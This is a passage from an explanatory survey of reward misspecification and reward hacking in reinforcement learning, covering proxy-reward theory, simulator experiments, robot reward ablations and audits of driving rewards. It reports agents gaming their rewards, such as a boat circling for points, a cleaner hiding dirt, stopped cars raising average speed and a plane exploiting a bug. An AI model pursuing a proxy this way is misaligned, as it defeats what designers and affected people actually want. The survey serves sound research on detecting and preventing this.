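### Partial neglect and fixed targets

An agent may retain some concern for what its reward leaves out, perhaps from earlier training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this case with a theory that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in 1991 for employees whose work is only partly measurable. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, with diminishing returns on each. An evaluation scores some of these qualities. The agent weights each scored quality by a mixture of its reward weight and its true weight, and each unscored quality by only a fraction of its true weight.

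Wang and Huang prove that unscored qualities get no more effort than they should, and normally less. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent counts the scored quality in full and the unscored one at half its true weight. Out of 100 units of effort, it spends 80 on the scored quality and 20 on the other, when the best split is 50 each. The total value is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5 per cent. If the agent gave the unscored quality no weight, it would spend nothing on it and the total would be 10.

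They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain more tools. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so if a fair share of those pairs can each fail in a distinct way, evaluators will cover a smaller and smaller part of what matters. Their assumptions support this conclusion, but not their further claim that the distortion must also increase. In the example above, if there were 100 equally important qualities and the evaluation scored only one, the loss would be about 0.5 per cent, because the agent would treat the other 99 alike.

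Another way to soften the problem might be to give the agent a target instead of something to maximise. The theorems above assume a proxy that always rises with its attributes, so they do not apply to a van told to arrive exactly 100 minutes after it sets off. Covering 100 km in that time takes an average of 60 km/h, which is close to the best speed. But traffic varies, and so does the arrival time. If T is the trip time in minutes and the reward is −(T − 100)², the average reward is

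−(average of T − 100)² − variance of T

Once the average arrival time is right, the agent can still gain reward by reducing the variance. It could drive at 150 km/h, arrive after 40 minutes and wait around the corner for an hour. Few traffic jams would then make it late, but its energy use would be as extreme as under the time-only reward, even though the target time is ordinary. A tolerance of ten minutes either way would weaken this incentive without removing it, because a longer delay would still be possible. How much the agent reduces the variance depends on how much reward it loses by doing so, and a term penalizing energy use would make it slow down.

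### Every attribute included, but traded off wrongly

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a designer is safe if the reward includes every attribute that people care about. Their "tradeoff proxies" rise with each of these attributes but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. An agent optimizing such a proxy at least ends on the Pareto front, because it never passes up a change that improves one attribute without worsening another.

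However, the front can contain very bad states. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible attribute levels are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to a true utility of η or less if and only if some point on the front has a true utility of η or less. So if the front contains a point that people would hate, some proxy that includes everything they care about leads there. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such proxy is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

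On the website, the worst points on the front have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a true utility of 10. One proxy that leads to such a point is the square of revenue plus half the sum of the squares of the other three attributes. For non-negative values, this proxy rises with every attribute, but it is highest when revenue is at 10 and the rest are at 0. The true utility there is lower than the 14.1 from leaving two attributes out completely.

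That proxy is peculiar, though, because it rewards extremes for their own sake. An ordinary weighted sum that gives revenue double its proper weight yields a true utility of 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. The designer would have to give revenue about six and a half times its proper weight to do as badly as the proxy with two attributes missing. In the van example, too, moderate errors in a weight did little damage. Cross and colleagues prove that a bad tradeoff proxy exists, but they say they have not shown that one is likely.

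The same is true of Cross and colleagues' other results, which concern proxies that agree with human judgement almost everywhere. They describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy could give the three safe settings the right values and still rank the crash highest. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a proxy that was right about 1,023 of them could have the same fault. They prove that in a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy will always meet the required rate of agreement, however high it is. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state. They concede that this is not a natural proxy, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce it.

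### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that can never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

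Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A higher proxy score then means at least one more clean room among the two that count, and a dirty kitchen can at most cancel that gain.

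Equal weights can be safe or unsafe in the same way. Suppose the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, in the order above, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any one room, so the proxy never reverses a preference. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen to having the other two rooms clean, which are worth 2.5 together, while the proxy ranks the two rooms higher.

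These cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values every room at 1 and the proxy omits the kitchen. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that cleans the attic one time in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, although its true reward is lower.

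Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give all of them the same score. This is because average return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so for each reward function there is one direction of change in those frequencies that raises the return fastest. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some change raises one return and lowers the other, and the agent can use random policies to shift the frequencies slightly in any direction.

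Ruling out policies with a low proxy score does not help, and neither does requiring the agent to be nearly deterministic, because the policy can still change slightly in every direction. If there are only finitely many policies, as when the robot may not randomise, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, apart from trivial cases. But the designer would still have to find it, and it may not be useful.

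A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts any reversal between two policies, including ones that no agent would come across in training. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty could count as a reversal, but Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. The attic-only proxy is also hackable, but a robot that starts by doing nothing and learns to clean the attic improves on both measures. The theorem rules out a guarantee, based on the reward alone, that training can never make things worse.

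### How likely is a harmful proxy?

Estimating how likely harm is requires assumptions about which options and which errors are common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make such assumptions for a large pool of options, each with a true score and a measured score equal to the true score plus a random error. They keep only the options with the highest measured scores and ask whether, among these, a higher measured score still indicates a better option.

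The effect of stricter selection on the true score depends on how common very large errors are. If errors and true scores both follow a normal distribution, the measure loses its value as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If true scores have a limited range and errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often, the average true score rises to a plateau, after which stricter selection neither helps nor harms. If errors follow a power law, under which enormous errors are not very rare, and have a heavier tail than the true scores, the options with the highest measured scores can be the worse ones within the selected group.

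For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true score over the whole pool, choosing from less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14 per cent. Choosing safely from the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A designer who finds a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary behaviour would probably accept the proxy and then train an agent that selects from far less than the top half.

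Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true score. An omitted objective usually breaks that assumption. When the van's reward leaves out energy, the error is the missing energy cost, and above 58 km/h it is largest where the true reward is lowest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and includes a case in which large errors tend to occur with low true scores. In that case, selecting harder on the measure pushes the true score towards zero, its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the loss is infinite, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true score.

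Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. The reward in their model depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent starts work. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between two levels. The higher level is the result of giving a robot random, untrained controls, so that it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower level is the result of having a superintelligent robot maximise a randomly chosen reward. It would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people.

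They prove a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary reward, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The division by p accounts for the agent's need for alternatives when a given safe outcome is impossible. If each safe outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million of them before the agent can expect to achieve one.

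The minimum depends only on these two quantities. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and optimising an arbitrary reward would yield 0.001, including an allowance for variation. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. Their conclusion that a safe fixed reward is out of reach depends on that estimate as much as on the theorem.

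The proof also assumes that, under the true reward, the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Teaching the agent that one blackout is bad would then teach it nothing about a slightly different blackout. People and trained models generalise much better than this. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and one group's value carries no information about another's. They argue that grouping may not reduce the burden much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

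Even under these pessimistic assumptions, an imperfect proxy can be useful to an agent that does not optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing at most that much which, optimised to the right level, does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Designers cannot learn from it which proxy that is or how far to optimise it.

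## Controlled experiments in simulated tasks

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to knock them over as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players.

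*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. It gives a similar example in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. To describe a proper stack, the designer would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up.

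OpenAI found the circling boat by accident, and its post doesn't compare the boat with an identical agent rewarded for finishing. In a controlled experiment, researchers write down both a true reward and a proxy, train agents on the proxy, and score their behaviour with the true reward. They can change one term while keeping the simulator and learning method fixed, so any consistent difference in behaviour is caused by that term. These experiments can't show how often designers make such mistakes in practice, because the researchers put the mistake in the proxy deliberately.

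Commercial language models are harder to study this way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that their developers use proprietary training methods, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of optimising a reward. The study instead trains smaller, openly available models directly in simple simulated worlds.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports a small controlled comparison in which a simulated cleaner can carry dirt away or merely cover it up. Unlike the true reward function, the proxy also rewards covering it up. An agent trained on the proxy delivered no dirt, scoring 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. A second agent, trained with a penalty equal to the gap between the two rewards, stopped concealing dirt and earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. It also scored 3 on the proxy,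 so the first agent had not maximised the proxy reward. Outside a simulator, a designer could not calculate this penalty without already knowing the true reward.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues, whose classes of misspecification came up earlier, ran a larger set of experiments. They used four simulators:

- Traffic: the agent drives some of the cars on a motorway, and a model of human drivers controls the rest.
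- Epidemic: the agent raises, lowers or maintains social distancing rules, which have five levels, in a population based on Austin, Texas.
- Insulin: the agent sets the insulin dose of a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.
- Riverraid: the agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari video game.

In each simulator, Pan and colleagues trained agents on a faulty proxy and measured the true reward. The policies were neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable values) as the smallest, depending on the task. A larger network can represent more complicated behaviour, so size served as a rough measure of the agent's capability.

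| Task | Fault in the proxy | Class | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
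| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, because agents beyond a certain size adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller networks.

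One of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with four of the other five. This fits the van example, in which moderate errors in a weight did little harm. But Pan and colleagues chose the faults and their sizes, so the five in nine can't be used to estimate how often a faulty reward does harm in practice.

In one traffic task, cars on a slip road have to join a busy motorway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy used the average speed of all vehicles instead of commute time. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

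A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose nine cars can drive at 100 km/h if the tenth stays on the slip road, while merging would slow all ten to 85 km/h. Stopping the tenth car gives the higher average speed, 90 km/h. However long that car waits, it lowers the average speed only by its own share, but every extra minute of waiting raises the average commute time.

In the epidemic task, the proxy reward counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. On average, this kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low. The true reward still fell, because it included a political cost for strict rules imposed while the public could see little infection. Someone who thought early action was worth some unpopularity might well prefer the larger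 networks' policy. The experiment shows that the agent neglected politics, but the judgement that this made the policy worse depends on the political term that Pan and colleagues wrote into the true reward.

In the insulin-control task, the proxy reward measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit, and the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall.

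Many people would consider health the true objective in the insulin task and money the secondary one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets up the task this way, with financial cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. A policy trained on the proxy saves money but does not minimise the patient's risk. In both versions of the task, the agent neglects what its reward leaves out. People have to decide which objective is the true one, because a simulator cannot determine this.

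### Harmless proxies and other measures of capability

One of the harmless proxies looks badly wrong. In Riverraid, players score points by destroying enemies, but this proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose along with the proxy. Some agents still exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

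The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. A proxy that does no harm when one kind of capability increases may therefore do harm when another does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this rise and fall occurs with high probability across a wide range of simulated environments and pairs of rewards.

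Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the agent could act and how much it could observe. When they allowed finer control of acceleration in the traffic task, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More testing for infections in the epidemic task had a similar but smaller effect. The proxy reward did not clearly rise in either case, so an engineer watching only that reward would have had no warning.

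Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward on sample runs may not reveal a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each network they examined. It was usually positive, even when the agent was hacking the reward, and among the cases they tested, only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Very highly correlated pairs did not lead to hacking, which fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that strong selection requires a very high correlation.

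They also tried to detect harmful policies automatically, by measuring how much an agent's choices differed from those of a smaller network that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector reached 88 per cent in the epidemic task but only 57 per cent for the proxy that measured speed near the merge. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

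### The reward of a walking robot

Pan and colleagues' rewards have only a few terms each, but rewards for walking robots often have more than a dozen. *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, lists the following reward terms, where torque is the turning force a motor applies at a joint.

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the commanded speed | 1.0 |
| Closeness to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
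| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 |
| Difference from a body height of 0.36 m, squared | −1.0 |
| Torques, squared | −0.00001 |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Change from one action to the next, squared | −0.01 |
| Number of collisions | −1.0 |
| Movement beyond the joint limits | −10.0 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | 1.0 |
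| Difference from the default posture, for standing still | −0.05 |
| Speed of feet slipping on the ground | −0.05 |

Only the top two terms describe the requested task, which is for the robot to move and turn as commanded. Most of the others discourage ways of moving that might damage the robot or make it unstable. The air-time term, which rewards steps longer than half a second, resembles reward shaping.

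As with the van, the weights mean little without the units. Suppose the body is 10 cm too low. The squared difference is 0.01, so the height penalty is 0.01. If twelve joints each exert a torque of 20 newton metres, the squares add up to 4,800 and the torque penalty is 0.048. The torque penalty is nearly five times the height penalty, although its weight is a hundred thousand times smaller.

### Removing the energy term

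Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used a much shorter reward for a four-legged robot:

reward = −20 × |forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20 × target speed

Power is an estimate of the energy the motors use per second. The last term is a bonus for each step the robot survives. A robot that stands still and uses no power loses as much for missing its target speed as it gains for surviving, so its reward is zero. A robot moving at exactly its target speed of 0.9 metres per second gets 18 minus the energy penalty, which is more than zero as long as it uses less than 450 watts. If the energy weight were ten times larger, that limit would fall to 45 watts, and standing still might earn more than moving.

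With this reward, the robot learned to walk at low speed, trot at medium speed and bounce at high speed, although no term described a gait. When Fu and colleagues trained policies without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly on the ground at all three speeds. Under one of these policies, it fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. Fu and colleagues concluded that such movements would not transfer to a physical robot and could burn out its motors.

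With the energy term, torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the robot's actions also fell during training, even though the reward left them out. Other designers often penalise each of these separately. But for rough ground, Fu and colleagues suggest adding penalties, such as one for hard impacts, because the terrain could otherwise wear out the hardware quickly. The training terrain also mattered, since all ten runs that used the energy term on perfectly flat ground produced unstable gaits.

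### Removing other terms

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, retrain it and compare the results. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) did this in *Acrobotics* with a reward for a four-legged robot that had to climb, jump and weave through an obstacle course. They estimated that between 87 and 100 per cent of robots trained with the full reward would complete the course. Without the torque penalty, 1.2 per cent did, and their squared torques were about twice as large. Without the penalty for abrupt changes between actions, 0.2 per cent completed it. Removing the collision penalty cut completion to 45 per cent.

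Other terms hardly mattered. The penalty for changes in torque had no detectable effect on completion, and Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest this may be because its weight was a million times smaller than that of the similar penalty on actions. Their estimate for the full reward comes from only four trained policies, so they could easily have missed small effects. Even with every term present, the robot ran about 41 per cent faster than commanded, probably because the reward for heading towards the goal never penalised excess speed.

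A robot that almost never finishes the course may have failed to learn, rather than learned to exploit its reward as the boat did. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such failures in a robot with wheels on its legs. The researchers had added a term that encourages smooth actions and another concerning leg effort. When they undid only the smoothness change, two of three training runs collapsed and the third produced a robot that rolled on its wheels instead of lifting its feet. When they undid both changes, no run collapsed and all three robots rolled. The effect of a term can therefore depend on which other terms are present, and an ablation that removes one term at a time can miss this.

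Penalties can also help while a robot is still learning. *Gait in Eight* (2025), a study on a physical robot, reports that additional penalties halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed.

Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SKATER*, trained a humanoid robot to move on inline skates with a reward of 22 terms. They used no motion-capture recordings, so the reward had to bring about the skating movement by itself. They then removed terms one at a time, repeating each test from five random starting points:

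| Reward | Runs without a fall | Energy per metre | Error in turning rate | Sideways slip of the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.6% | 114 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without the left-right symmetry term | 99.2% | 140 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Without the main balance term | 87.2% | 82 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Without the wheel-slip term | 91.4% | 167 | 0.29 | 2.54 |

Without the symmetry term, the robot fell less often, but it shuffled, steered worse and used 23 per cent more energy. A designer who counted only falls would miss these effects and conclude that the term was harmful. Removing the main balance term cut energy use by 28 per cent, but the robot lifted its feet as if stepping and fell more often. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a trade-off between several objectives instead of ranking the rewards by survival.

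*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Peiros and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated agent to roll an injured person from front to back, with a reward that includes a penalty for bending or twisting the spine. With the full reward, the agent completed 85 per cent of rolls and met all the safety limits in 70 per cent. Without the spinal penalty, it completed 59 per cent, none of them safely, and the peak deviation of the spine rose from 15.1 to 25.6 degrees, above the limit of 16.8.

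The agent without the spinal penalty also used about 23 per cent less force. That would be expected if it gave up spinal alignment to reduce the force penalty, though its unfinished rolls may account for part of the difference. Completion also fell without the spinal penalty, so the penalty seems to have helped the agent learn the roll as well as protecting the patient. Williams and colleagues tested the policies only on five simulated bodies and say that use on people would first require formal safety guarantees.

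### When a wide range of weights works

Some experiments have found that the exact weights matter little. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) describes an agent that controls the flow of a heated fluid. Its reward includes two extra terms that encourage smooth control. Across a hundredfold range of either term's weight, the main result, a measure of heat transfer, stayed between 1.85 and 1.91. Three training runs with identical weights but different random seeds gave results from 1.83 to 2.11. Researchers who compare rewards using one run each can therefore mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the weights.

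The broadest test of this kind is Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The main tasks were pressing whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, pointing at a target in mid-air and following a moving target. The reward had three parts:

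reward = bonus weight × (1 if the goal is reached, otherwise 0) − distance weight × distance to the target − effort weight × effort

In the button task without an effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 per cent. The main drawback of a large bonus was slower training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made hardly any difference. Designers who spend days searching for exact weights may be wasting their time on tasks like this one, where a single training run can take 12 to 72 hours.

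The wide range did not extend to zero. With no bonus, the finger approached the right button but touched it from the side without pressing it properly. A bonus weight of 0.25 was also too low. With no distance term, the agent usually succeeded with only one of the four buttons. Selder and colleagues found the same in a task where the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. The agent succeeded every time with both terms, in 40 per cent of trials with only the distance term, and never with only the bonus.

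The right size for a bonus also depended on how often the agent could collect it. The agent received the bonus once per press in the button task, but at every moment its finger was inside the target when it was following a moving target. In the moving-target task, a bonus weight of 8 made tracking less accurate than a weight of 1 or below.

Of the terms in the reward, effort could most easily cause problems when included. Selder and colleagues tested four formulas for it. In the button task, weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on the formula. At weights above 10, agents trained with three of the formulas either failed the task or pressed only the nearest button, and some did not move at all. An arm that hangs still uses little effort, so once the penalty for moving exceeds what the agent can gain from the bonus and from getting closer, staying still is the best policy,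 even though the reward still includes the task.

Leaving effort out usually did no visible harm. Agents still succeeded, though in some versions they pressed one button with the back of the hand. Selder and colleagues advise designers to start without an effort term and add one only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles. They measured different things from Fu and colleagues, whose result seems to conflict with theirs. Selder and colleagues scored success and speed, and judged from videos whether a movement looked natural. An arm that pressed the right button with needless effort would count as a success, and a simulated arm has no motors that the extra effort could burn out.

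## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their authors

Most of the faulty rewards in those experiments were faulty on purpose. To see what researchers write when they are trying to get the reward right, Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of them closely and had to write to the authors for details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time-step length and the conditions that end a run.

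Thirteen of the 19 reward functions encouraged the agent to follow heuristics, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. These behaviours often accompany good driving but aren't goals in themselves. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed a guarantee of this kind. One team did notice that its racing car took poor lines partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

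### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues organised the audit around eight checks, which designers can apply to other tasks. Failing some checks means that the reward is wrong, while failing others only suggests that the designer should look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Fault |
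| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs in the opposite order to the one people agree on | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | Fault |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep misbehaving in a way that the reward pays for | Fault |
| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that people care about | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
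| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until agents performed well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or of the task's definition | Warning |

Designers can easily overlook redundancy between objectives. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car, so using both may count that damage twice. Knox and colleagues suggest excluding repair costs from the collision penalty.

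They found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that the designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight author teams that described how they arrived at their reward had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This process removes the faults that show up in testing, but the resulting reward may suit only the learning algorithm and the roads that the team used.

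Designers can check how a reward function ranks outcomes without training an agent. Knox and colleagues compared the return for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return for staying parked. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough information for the calculation, and the reward functions in seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven reward functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

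The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, defines a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely. On Knox and colleagues' reading, it deducts only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, which is what the car earns by advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre. For a 1 km trip, they estimate a return of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Crashing lowers the return almost entirely because the car misses the rest of the trip. An agent that can drive well therefore still gains by avoiding the crash, but one that cannot drive safely gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked.

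### How much risk a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards scored the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues gave them a harder test by asking how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher than driving.

Suppose a reward gives S points for arriving, deducts C points for a crash halfway and gives 0 for staying parked. If the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking have the same average return when

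p × S = (1 − p) × C

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) = C/S trips for each crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip length, so

kilometres per crash = (C/S + 0.5) × trip length

If a car earns 100 points for arriving and loses 50 for crashing on a 10 km trip, the break-even distance between crashes is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10, or 10 km. A car that crashes even slightly less often than that scores better by driving than by staying at home. For the break-even distance to be a million kilometres, C/S (the crash penalty divided by the arrival reward) would have to be about 100,000, which means a penalty of about 10 million points.

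One of the two rewards came from a paper on crossing junctions. It gave 1 point for a successful crossing, deducted 10 for a collision, and deducted 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, so a car that never moved lost 1 point by the time limit. A car that drove therefore scored the same as one that stayed still if it crashed about once for every five successful crossings, or once every 0.11 km. For the other reward, this break-even rate was about one crash per kilometre.

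For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes. These figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and the human rates include only crashes reported to the police, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

### Why designers keep crash penalties small

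A crash penalty of 10 million can prevent the agent from learning to drive. Suppose a half-trained agent crashes on one trip in a thousand. If it gets 100 points for arriving, its average return is about −9,900 per trip, while a parked car gets 0. The agent correctly learns not to move, and then it gets no more driving practice.

*DriveMind* (2025) compares a new driving system with several earlier reward functions. One of these gave no positive reward for driving, and agents trained on it with either of two learning algorithms ended up almost stationary. Another produced comfortable driving that was often too cautious, because large safety penalties dominated the reward.

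Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward is part of the task's definition and should not change with the agent's skill. In their view, an agent that crashes once in a thousand trips should stay parked. To get past this stage, they suggest starting training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They did not test either method and list a demonstration as future work.

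Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that a common learning algorithm could do without most of the usual shaping terms. Their reward is based mainly on the share of the route completed, and an infraction either ends the run or multiplies the score by a factor below one. When they processed more data in each training update, the algorithm failed to optimise a popular shaped reward but did well on theirs. This weakens part of the case for shaping but doesn't resolve the question of risk. If ending the run is the only penalty for a crash, a car that crashes halfway keeps half the route's reward and still scores higher than a parked car.

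*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against expressing firm clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because an optimiser can still violate them if it gains enough reward elsewhere. It also recommends testing how the learned policy changes with the reward's definition. If small changes to the definition lead to very different treatment, it argues, the study has found a problem with the specification rather than the best treatment.

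### Later audits of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, covered newer driving papers along with several that Knox and colleagues had audited. They listed nine papers whose rewards left out comfort, and found that the rewards consistently left out economic matters such as fuel. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, such as region or weather. Many deducted the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others measured progress by speed or distance alone, so a car could earn the reward while driving away from its destination.

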